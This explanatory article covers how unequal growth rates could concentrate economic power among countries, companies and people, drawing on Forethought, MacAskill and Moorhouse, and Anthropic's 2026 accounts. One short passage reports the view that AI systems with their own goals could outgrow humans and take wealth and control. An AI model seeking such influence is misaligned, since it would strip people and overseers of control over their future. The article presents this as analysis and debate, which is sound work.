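# How unequal growth rates could concentrate power among people, companies, countries and AI systems

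## How a difference in growth rates changes who holds power

When the wealth, capability or influence of one person, company, country or other actor grows faster than everyone else's, its share of the world's total rises. Power can become concentrated this way without conquest or theft. Economists have long studied this process in fortunes, firms and the rise and decline of nations. It has drawn new attention because advanced AI might make growth much faster and much more uneven. People who study the question disagree about whether one actor would end up in lasting control and, if so, which.

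The usual measure of relative power is an actor's share of some total, such as world output or wealth. An actor outgrows the rest when faster growth leaves it with more than everyone else combined.

### Kinds of power, and why shares matter

Power can be economic, political or cultural. Economic power is command over output, wealth and compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI). A company that owns a fifth of the world's AI chips can decide who trains models on them and at what price. Political power is control of laws, offices and force. A government can forbid that company to sell abroad and send inspectors or soldiers if it does. Cultural power is influence over what people read, believe and imitate. The firm behind a popular chatbot chooses how the chatbot handles questions about an election, and millions of voters read the answers.

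In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) divide power more finely, into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic and narrative power fit under culture, and authoritative and physical power under politics. They also argue that some AI systems now function as actors in their own right, alongside people, states and enterprises. A system that screens job applicants or decides on loans distributes resources whether or not it is conscious. On this view, it makes sense to ask what share of power AI systems hold.

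Absolute size matters a great deal for how well people live, but much less when actors compete for something only one of them can have. If every bidder for a plot of land doubles their money, the same bidder wins at a higher price. Elections, wars and competition for an audience's attention work in much the same way.

The unsigned essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats power as roughly "flexible influence over the future" and uses money to show how unequal growth shifts it. An investor with $100 loses $50 to a rival firm. The rival then triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles the remaining $50. After ten years the investor has $51,200, about a thousand times the $50 they started with, but less than 2% of the two parties' combined wealth. The investor has done very well if the goal was a comfortable retirement, but can no longer outbid the rival.

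A large share of resources does not by itself give an actor control, since smaller actors can combine theirs against it. An actor with more than half can outspend any coalition, though this may not let it change laws or beliefs.

### A lasting difference in rates

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time stays the same. When everyone grows exponentially at the same rate, each one's share of the total stays the same. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought gives the example of an American economy eight times the size of the British one. If both grow at the same rate, the American economy will still be eight times the size of the British one in a century.

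Let the rates differ and the ratio of the two sizes changes exponentially too. If A and B start at sizes A₀ and B₀ and grow at rates gA and gB, then after t years

A(t)/B(t) = (A₀/B₀) · e^((gA − gB)t)

The rates here are continuously compounded, so yearly growth of 5% enters as ln 1.05, or about 0.049. How fast the ratio of the two actors' sizes changes depends only on the gap between their rates. If they start level and A grows at 5% a year while B grows at 3%, the gap is about 0.019 and A needs about 120 years to become ten times B's size. If A grows at 100% and B at 50%, the gap is about 0.29 and the same lead takes eight years.

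A technology that multiplied every economy's growth rate by the same factor would make them diverge faster. If A's growth rate rose from 5% to 50% and B's from 3% to 30%, A would still grow at five thirds of B's rate, but it would gain a tenfold lead in 16 years instead of 120.

The weak point of this route is that the difference in growth rates has to last. A difference of two percentage points would have to survive for more than a century, through wars, changes of government and attempts by everyone behind to copy the leader. A difference large enough to need only eight years, or two American presidential terms, might well last that long. The shift is also hard to notice early from shares alone, because an actor that gains steadily on all the others takes about as long to go from 1% of the total to 10% as it does to go from 10% to half.

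### Growth that speeds up with size

In the arithmetic so far, the leader's growth rate does not depend on the size of its lead. If a larger share makes an actor grow faster relative to others, its share rises further and concentration reinforces itself. For example, an AI company with more revenue can buy more compute, train better models and earn more revenue.

The simplest mathematical version makes the growth rate proportional to size. If Y is the actor's size and k a constant, then

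(dY/dt)/Y = kY, so dY/dt = kY²

Divide both sides by Y². The left side is then the rate at which −1/Y rises, which means that 1/Y falls by k every year:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

Turn both sides upside down and the result is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

This is hyperbolic growth, a form of superexponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling is quicker than the last. Forethought uses the same equation for whole countries.

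Suppose A starts at size 2 and B at size 1, with k = 0.02. A initially grows at 4% a year and B at 2%.

| Year | Size of A | Size of B | A's growth rate | B's growth rate | Ratio | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4% | 2% | 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 7% | 2.5% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.7 | 20% | 3.3% | 6 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 1.9 | 100% | 3.8% | 26 | 96% |

Both actors follow the same rule, and B falls behind even though its own growth rate almost doubles. If each had kept its initial growth rate, A would be a little over three times B's size in year 24. Most of the divergence comes in the last few years, when A doubles in size in well under three years. Forethought makes the same point about countries, that one could grow to make up the vast majority of the world economy this way only if output came to double every couple of years.

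In year 25 the formula makes A infinitely large, which is impossible for a real economy. The assumption must therefore have failed earlier, because energy, materials or useful new ideas ran short, so the curve is not a forecast. The limit also affects how long A's lead lasts. Suppose both actors face the same ceiling, at size 50. A reaches it in year 24 and stops growing, while B continues along its own curve and reaches it in year 49. A's enormous lead is then gone 25 years after A hit the ceiling, unless A did something in the meantime to preserve it.

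The equation also assumes that each actor's growth depends only on its own size. Trade and copying break this assumption because they let actors contribute to each other's growth. It is also disputed whether real economies would grow superexponentially. Forethought thinks there is good reason to expect this once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, but acknowledges that most economists expect no large acceleration.

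### Luck

Concentration can also arise where nobody has any advantage. For example, 1,024 people might each start with one unit of wealth and, in every round, have an even chance of doubling their wealth or keeping it unchanged. If the results match the odds exactly, then after ten rounds one person has 1,024 units, ten have 512 and forty-five have 256, while the median person has 32. Those top 56 people, about 5.5% of the group, hold 30% of the total wealth. After twenty rounds with a larger group, about 2% of the people would hold that share.

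In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that an actor's chances of growing by any given percentage do not depend on its size. Under this rule, known as Gibrat's law, gains and losses compound, so the gap between the lucky and the unlucky keeps widening and the largest actors' share of the total keeps rising. That share stops rising only if something pulls fortunes back towards the middle, such as inheritance taxes, division among heirs, or new competitors that reduce the largest firms' profits.

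It can be very hard to tell luck from self-reinforcing growth at a single point in time, since both produce a few giants and many small actors. But a leader whose size feeds its growth has better odds of growing next year than everyone else, while a leader that was only lucky has the same odds.

Recent changes at the top of the stock market look more like the former. Apple passed the chipmaker Nvidia on 30 October 2026 to become the world's most valuable company, at $5.03 trillion against $4.93 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026). Three weeks later Nvidia had fallen to fourth place, behind Google's parent Alphabet, according to Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تتراجع إلى رابع أكبر شركة في العالم في القيمة السوقية* (2026). This is thin evidence, because a few weeks of share prices mostly reflect investors changing their minds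 about future profits, and all of these companies are enormous whatever their order.

### Where shares stand now

Which country has the largest economy depends on how one converts currencies. The United States leads at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on October forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts world output in 2026 at just above $128 trillion, with $32.64 trillion (about 25%) from the United States and $21.55 trillion (about 17%) from China. China leads at purchasing-power parity, which corrects for the fact that the same goods cost less in some countries. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output in 2025 on this measure and the United States 14.6%. Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, including chips and weapons, and purchasing-power parity is the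 better guide to how much it makes. No country is close to half of world output on either measure.

World output is forecast to grow about 3.1% a year, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), and at that pace it would double in about 23 years. Output was already concentrated in a few countries, and the G7 countries, China and India alone produce 56% of it by the IMF's purchasing-power figures. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show by itself whether shares of output are shifting. That requires comparing the 32 countries' share of growth with their share of output.

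Companies are far smaller than the largest countries. A company's annual sales are easier to compare with a country's annual output than its market value is, because market value, such as Apple's $5 trillion, reflects all expected future profits. Walmart, for many years the largest company by sales, took in about $681 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or about 0.6% of world output. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because most of the money goes to its suppliers.

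Personal wealth is much more concentrated, at least across groups of people. The World Inequality Report 2026 estimated that the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of it and the poorest half own about 2%.

These starting points greatly affect how long it takes to reach half of world output. A country that produces 25% of world output and grows at 5% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%, would pass half in a little under 60 years. A company that starts with 0.5% would take about 275 years at the same rates. If the growth rates were 100% and 50% instead, the country would take about four years and the company about 18.

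### Six views of where this leads

One view is that the country leading in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought thinks this is probably possible, but only with a concerted effort to stop others from copying the leader's technology. A second view is that a single company could do the same by using a temporary monopoly on the best AI to build its own factories and robots. A third is that the gap will open between people, because once machines do most of the work, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the largest owners can reinvest the most.

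Others think that the AI systems themselves will outgrow humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people, and people who hold this view expect wealth and control to pass to AI systems eventually. Others disagree with all four views and expect competition and copying to keep power spread out. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave one version of the premise behind this expectation, which is that whatever an AI with its own goals could do to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. The last view is that governments, armies and coups will settle who rules long before compound growth can.

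## The view that one country could outgrow the rest of the world

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Davidson deliberately left out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he described his conclusions as tentative.

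### Why the largest economy might pull away

The argument begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. A country today can't quickly turn its output into more workers, but it can once AI and robots are able to do most jobs, because its factories can make the chips and robots needed to run the next factories. More output then provides more labour, which produces still more output, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as in the hyperbolic equation above. Under that rule, the country that starts out largest ends up with nearly all of the world's output.

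Davidson explains the size of the effect by treating the lead as a head start in time. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path and the leader's economy is 50% larger. At 3% growth, the follower is about 14 years behind, and it stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

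MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, get a similar result from a gentler curve. They let an economy's size at time t be e^(tⁿ), with n greater than 1, and put group A further along this curve than group B by a fixed time c. The ratio of A's size to B's is then

R(t) = e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ)

With n = 1 this is ordinary exponential growth, and the ratio never changes. With n = 2 and c = 1 the exponent simplifies to 2t + 1, so A is 2.7 times B's size at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. This curve never becomes infinite, so the gap widens even without the impossible last stretch of the hyperbolic formula, though this assumes that B never shortens A's head start.

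### Trade raises the requirement to half of world output

Countries that trade supply one another with parts, machines and ideas, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States, which produces a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, those producing the other three quarters could keep trading with each other and would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

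He doubts that the United States could bargain its way from a quarter of world output to a half. A country whose share would shrink without a deal can't demand most of the gains from one, and a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. But a country with more than half would come out ahead even without trade, so it can hold out for terms that keep it ahead.

Davidson thinks the country leading in AI could plausibly reach half of world output, and he cites Britain as a precedent. Britain's share rose about eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, the American share of world output would be a little over 70%. The same increase would raise China's share, which Davidson puts at a fifth, to two thirds.

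This is a loose comparison. More than half of those 400 years came before the industrial revolution, Britain never came close to producing half of world output, and by 1900 the American economy was already larger than the British one. But the argument needs much less than an eightfold rise, because the ratio only has to triple for the United States and quadruple for China. At purchasing-power parity, the United States starts from only 14.6% of world output and its ratio would have to rise almost sixfold, while China's would still have to quadruple.

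A bloc of countries might already produce more than half of world output, without waiting for AI. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), and gets just over half. Without Australia, the total would fall below half. The bloc also has a majority only at market exchange rates. By purchasing power, the G7 countries and India together produce about 36%.

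### Doing without everyone else's factories

Haircuts and computer chips are counted in the same units when calculating a country's share of output, but an economy cut off from the world can't replace one with the other. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover decades of engineering before it could make more of these machines.

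In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared China with the G7 and its partners at eight layers of the AI supply chain. They found that China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices and is ahead in energy. The G7 and its partners dominate semiconductors, cloud computing and digital applications, and have a slight edge in communications networks. The two sides are level in AI models. Rhodium Group warns that China could use its hold on magnets and batteries to cut short American plans for robots and autonomous vehicles. An economy that grows by building robots would depend heavily on those parts.

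Davidson accepts that breaking off trade would be very costly, but doesn't think this defeats the argument. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half after it, and could go on to outgrow the rest. It might not even need to stop trading, since the threat would give the others reason to offer it a favourable deal. It could also withdraw gradually, which Davidson finds especially plausible. Its output would then never fall, but would grow more slowly than with full trade.

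Fast growth would make the loss easier to accept. An economy that has shrunk to a third of its size needs 37 years to recover at 3% annual growth, 19 months if output doubles every year, and 11 days if it doubles every week. No elected government would choose a 37-year recovery, but some might accept 19 months of hardship in return for lasting dominance.

The example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose instead that the leader starts with 60 units and falls to a third of that, while everyone else starts with 40 and falls only to half. Each side then has 20, and the leader has lost its majority. The advantage therefore goes to the side that can better replace its lost imports, and a country's share of world output is a poor guide to how well it can do so. Gradual withdrawal would reduce the damage, but it would also give the other side time to find substitutes.

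### Copying

Davidson takes technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others, much more seriously. The leader has to make every discovery itself, while followers can buy, copy or steal the results. Even an announcement can help them. When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Paying customers can also train their own models on a model's outputs, and anyone who gets hold of a chip or a robot can take it apart to study how it works.

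He also expects the leader's own companies to spread the technology because they would profit from it. If the United States had the best AI, it would have an enormous supply of cognitive labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers would be in other countries. An American AI could instruct workers in a German factory on how to make better robots with the machines they already have. Both sides would gain a great deal, so American companies would compete to make such deals. Germany and many other countries would then produce the first advanced robots, which would build the next generation there too.

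Who profits depends on how many American companies sell AI. A single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several compete, the German factory owner can bargain for lower prices and might keep most of the gains instead. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AIs not to help foreigners copy anything.

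To stop this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make its companies and citizens richer. A sale to Germany benefits the buyer and the seller, but it also teaches other German companies how the technology works, which the seller has no reason to care about. A ban would lower American output but raise the American share of future world output. It would also send customers to Chinese competitors. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* already predicts that low prices will carry Chinese models into developing economies.

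Davidson doubts that the United States, as it is now, would make this effort. Its companies compete with one another, and many Americans would dislike impoverishing friendly democracies for the sake of dominance. A small group that had seized power in a coup might feel differently, and could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block sales. A bloc of democracies might also agree to keep the technology from authoritarian countries, as the United States already tries to do with export controls on AI chips.

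### The precedent problem

If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the world economy, any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. But 26 of those 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the winning group would shrink from 26 to 14, then to 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Nearly all of the original 51 would eventually lose, so they have a good reason not to form the bloc.

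Davidson offers four replies. People sometimes take such risks anyway, as coup plotters do. A shared ideology might unite the first bloc and leave no similar cause for a smaller group to rally around. AI might let the bloc's members make binding promises never to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing.

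The last reply works for a country, though it makes control of the government enormously valuable. It doesn't work for a bloc, because a bloc has no common government. In Davidson's list of allies, the United States produces almost exactly half of the bloc's output. If AI raised that share even slightly, the United States could outgrow its allies after they had helped it exclude China. European governments would presumably foresee this risk before deciding whether to join.

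### What Davidson concludes

Davidson thinks that whichever of the United States and China leads in AI could probably outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether it would. He thinks the most likely scenario is that the United States and its allies extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A leader might then use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space.

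Parts of this programme already have support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Anthropic sells AI and competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially if its advice were followed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the United States should ensure that its resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. But staying ahead is a much smaller goal than outgrowing everyone else, because a bloc could stay ahead for decades without its share of world output rising.

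CNAS also expects that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate. It would have to find tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth and influence. The think tank advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first. A country trying to keep its AGI from spreading would therefore have to defend against the full resources of a rival state as well as other competitors.

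### Could a small country do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, thought Davidson was too cautious. In a reply to the essay, he argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, its rivals would take months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then the product would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop once AI systems had replaced the engineers who know the secrets.

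He then went further, claiming that a country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world if AI improved as quickly as in *AI 2027* and nobody attacked the country or imposed an embargo on it. He thought this could be true even of China, or perhaps Israel. Six months of progress at 100 times the normal pace would equal 50 years of normal progress.

Davidson asked why copying would speed up less than inventing, since the same AI can do both and the copier has a finished product to study. Kokotajlo answered that the copier would have worse AI, or none. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, this is a disagreement about whether the head start c shrinks as growth accelerates. With n = 2, B would have to cut the head start from 1 to about 0.24 by t = 2 to keep A's lead at its original 2.7 times. B might copy that much faster with AI as capable as A's, but unassisted human engineers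 would not.

Davidson estimated that a six-month lead at *AI 2027* speeds might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He conceded that Germany might then be unable to catch up using Chinese AI, but he expected the burst of software progress to end. Others would then obtain AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of factory building still to come. He also thought companies such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead.

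Another difficulty with the Israel example was that, without close cooperation between the state and the company that owned the AI, the company would do most of its business with foreigners. Israel would then end up with a large share of world output only if the company could outgrow the world by itself. Kokotajlo replied that he thought it potentially could, though he had already conceded that a rival with more than ten times Israel's computing power would probably catch up quickly.

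The remaining disagreement was largely about factories. The table shows how fast a leading country's stock of machines and buildings would have to double for that country to own half the world's total within six months. The calculation assumes that a country's share of productive capital equals its share of output at market exchange rates, and that other countries' stocks stay constant.

| Leader | Starting share | Doublings needed | Doubling time needed |
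|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| China | 17% | 2.3 | 2.6 months |
| Israel | about 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days |

Davidson estimated a doubling time of about one year just after AGI, though he came to think that a further burst of software progress could shorten it. At one year per doubling, the United States would need a lead of 19 months to outgrow the rest of the world, and Israel would need more than seven years. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the current gap between American and Chinese models at only about two to three months. Kokotajlo's claim about the United States therefore requires much less than his claim about small countries, which depends on radically new manufacturing within months of the AI breakthrough. He gave superintelligent AI a chance of between 5% and 50% of achieving something like such manufacturing in under three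 months.

### Could autocracies outgrow democracies?

In the scenario Davidson considers most likely, democracies outgrow authoritarian countries, but the reverse could also happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that authoritarian governments might expand industry faster because they can reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such governments could lose the race to AGI and still become industrially dominant. By November 2026, Forethought had a podcast episode on whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

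Reinvestment can have a very large effect in an automated economy. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, a set of automated factories can build an equal number of new factories every two years. A country that uses 75% of its factories to build more doubles its stock about every two and a half years. A country that uses 40%, and makes consumer goods with the rest, takes just over four years to double its stock. If both start with the same number, the first country has ten times as many factories as the second after about 21 years. If factories could copy themselves in two months, the first country would reach that lead in about 21 months.

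Today, saving and investing more makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate, because machines need workers. A second excavator adds little if there is only one driver. Robots would remove that limit until land, energy or materials ran short.

China already invests about 40% of its output and the United States about 20%. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, the Chinese state has more than 2,000 investment funds that put trillions of yuan into sectors such as semiconductors and robots. An autocracy can also adopt policies that voters would reject. The Loop's *Playing the long game* gives the examples of a dam that powers industry but displaces millions of people, and a ban on popular consumer goods to increase saving. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if any country waived permits and grew as fast as it could, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

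The historical record gives this argument only partial support. The same author in The Loop gives more weight to systematic studies of democracy and growth than to the advantages of unpopular policies, and reads those studies as favouring democracy. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, describes an "autocratic gamble" in which growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, with successes such as China, Singapore and South Korea in the late twentieth century and some very bad results. Averages are less reassuring here than they are for deciding which system to live under, because it would take only one exceptionally fast-growing autocracy to outgrow everyone else.

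China's rise shows how much one country can matter. Calvin roughly calculated that democracies' share of world income rose from 1980 to about 2000 and then began to fall, largely because of Chinese growth.

Economists also disagree about how much investment contributes to growth. Asterisk's *Why Isn't the Whole World Rich?* recounts Greg Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil's finding that countries which put more of their output into physical capital tended to grow faster. The UnPopulist's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* quotes William Easterly's objection that if investment mattered that much, poor countries would offer very high returns on capital and grow faster than rich ones, and they do not. Easterly's evidence is a good reason to doubt that forced saving made poor countries rich. It is a weaker guide to economies in which machines build machines, because both sides studied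 economies that needed human workers.

Democracies can also invest heavily when the returns are high. In *AGI Won't Come. Then What?*, Roth puts AI capital spending by large technology companies in 2026 at 2.36% of output in the United States and 0.49% in China. His figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends, but American investors clearly did not need a government order. If robots paid for themselves within months, their owners would have a strong reason to reinvest.

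Forced investment can also go into the wrong things. Some economists have long argued that central planners can't gather the information that prices carry, and AI might weaken this objection by doing the calculations. A reader of Forethought's podcast page replied that prices also reveal what people want and what they would accept in return for working, which even a very capable AI might struggle to discover. This problem would matter less to a government that wanted only more factories and weapons.

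An autocracy would have to meet the same requirement as any other country to reach half of world output, and China would need the G7 group's chips to do so. A country that waived permits would also attract foreign builders. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of very fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took ten months to build, when one to three years is normal. The cars count towards Chinese output, but much of the profit goes to Tesla, an American company.

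## The view that one company could pull away from all others

A company, rather than a country, could be the one to pull away, because much of the profit from an automated factory goes to the company that owns it, wherever the factory is. The usual candidate is the developer of the best AI. Better models would bring it more revenue and investment, which it would spend on more compute to train still better models.

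Every AI company goes through this loop, so the loop widens the largest company's lead only if that company gains more from each round than its rivals do.

### Why the largest company might gain most

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, and serving customers costs half of revenue. A company with $40 billion of revenue has $10 billion left over, while a company with $20 billion has nothing. The first company can afford a larger training run next year, but the second would need investors to pay for one. Large film studios and drug companies have the same advantage, which economists understand well.

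A popular model also gives its company data about the model's mistakes, such as conversations in which a chatbot fails and code that programmers reject. The company could use this data to train a better model and attract more users, who would supply more data. This link is more speculative, because many business customers forbid training on their data and companies publish little about how much the remaining data helps.

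A developer can also use its own models before anyone else. Companies already use some models that they have not released, according to *Extreme power concentration* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. If such a model speeds up research, its owner builds the next one sooner, and rivals can't buy the same help. 80,000 Hours thinks this could give one developer a lasting lead once AI can do AI research by itself, but also that the burst of progress might not last and others might catch up. Keeping a model back also costs the company the revenue it would have earned from customers.

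### What Anthropic's accounts document

Anthropic published detailed accounts covering much of the loop before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The number of business customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Better models are the most likely reason, but we can't tell from the accounts how much of the growth came from a general rush to buy AI.

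Anthropic's revenue has also begun to exceed its spending on compute. At the end of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in a little over two dollars per dollar spent, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion.

Investors still have to pay for much of the expansion. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was $1.62 billion in the first half of the year. But it owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). To cover such bills, it raised $65 billion from investors in May and a record $81.3 billion when it went public, a sum reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The loop therefore depends on both what the company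 earns now and what investors expect it to earn.

More computing power produces better models, but with diminishing returns. Each equal reduction in a model's errors takes several times as much computing power as the one before. A company with twice its rival's computing power might have only a slightly better model, and it would gain much from this only if large numbers of customers chose the best one.

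If the loop made growth speed up with size, Anthropic's percentage growth should have risen as the company grew. Revenue rose by almost 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it rose by only 45% from the second to the third, to $16.8 billion. These figures do not fit the hyperbolic curve, though three quarters is a short record. A company whose growth is slowing can also still gain share if its rivals grow even more slowly.

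Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $81 billion by the end of October, doubling every six or seven months. The run rate is now about 0.06% of world output, or an eighth of Walmart's sales. At that pace it would equal half of today's world output in five or six years, but Anthropic itself warned that growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

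Part of the money also goes to other companies, because Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, some of which develop competing models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that cloud providers are best placed to win because AI developers keep needing more compute. Roth estimates that large American technology companies' capital spending on AI will be about $770 billion in 2026, while Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year was $482 million. Anthropic now plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This would keep more of the money inside the company but require far more of it at the start.

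### Davidson's calculation for a company

At the end of his essay for Forethought, Davidson asked whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which is much harder than dominating the AI industry. He imagined a developer that automates AI research before anyone else and gains a temporary monopoly on frontier AI. It could then buy most of the world's AI chips, because its superior demonstrations would attract investors and its better algorithms would get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. For some months or years, the company would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

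That labour needs machines, buildings and robots to act through, and everyone else owns about $400 trillion of these. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on buying them would need 200 years to acquire half. It would have to build equipment that builds more equipment, and do so before a rival ended its monopoly. Davidson generously gives the company $1 trillion of physical capital to start with and nine more months. If the capital doubles every month, the result is

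$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. If it doubles every d months instead, the company has 2^(9/d) trillion dollars after nine months. The table assumes that everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.

| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Share of the world total | Time needed to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 56% | 8.6 months |
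| 2 months | $23 trillion | 5% | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2% | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 0.4% | 8.6 years |

With yearly doubling, the company would still be insignificant when its monopoly ended. More money at the start would not help much, because the company would have to begin with about $240 trillion to pass $400 trillion in nine months at that rate. All the large technology companies combined are spending less than $1 trillion on AI this year.

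Davidson expects yearly doubling just after AGI and would bet against monthly doubling at that point, but the prospect of a further burst of software progress later made a fast enough rate seem more plausible to him. Overall, he thinks a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't. It would need a strong monopoly and machines that copy themselves very quickly, and governments would have to leave it alone. Governments would have strong reasons to intervene, because a company with that much industry could make weapons.

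Governments would have little time to act, though. If the company doubled its physical capital every month, it would own only about 7% of the world's total after five months, but it would pass half within another four months.

A company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have one advantage over a country. It could refuse any sale that would help its customers catch up, whereas a country would struggle to stop its competing businesses from selling their technology abroad.

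### Monopolies further up the supply chain

A company trying to buy most of the world's compute would depend on suppliers with stronger monopolies than its own. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust authorities use. The index squares each company's share of a market and adds up the results:

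HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a market of four equal-sized companies scores 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would be just as concentrated. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The data come from market research firms, official statistics and OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many AI models. Akimitsu left out the squared market shares of small companies that the sources report only as a group, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

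| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

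Concentration is higher closer to the physical inputs. For raw materials, Akimitsu compares countries instead of companies. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips.

These suppliers could prevent an AI company from pulling away by charging more, or by selling to its rivals. TSMC might well prefer several competing customers to one that could dictate terms. But an AI company that reserved most of TSMC's packaging capacity could leave its rivals short of chips, because they would have almost no other supplier.

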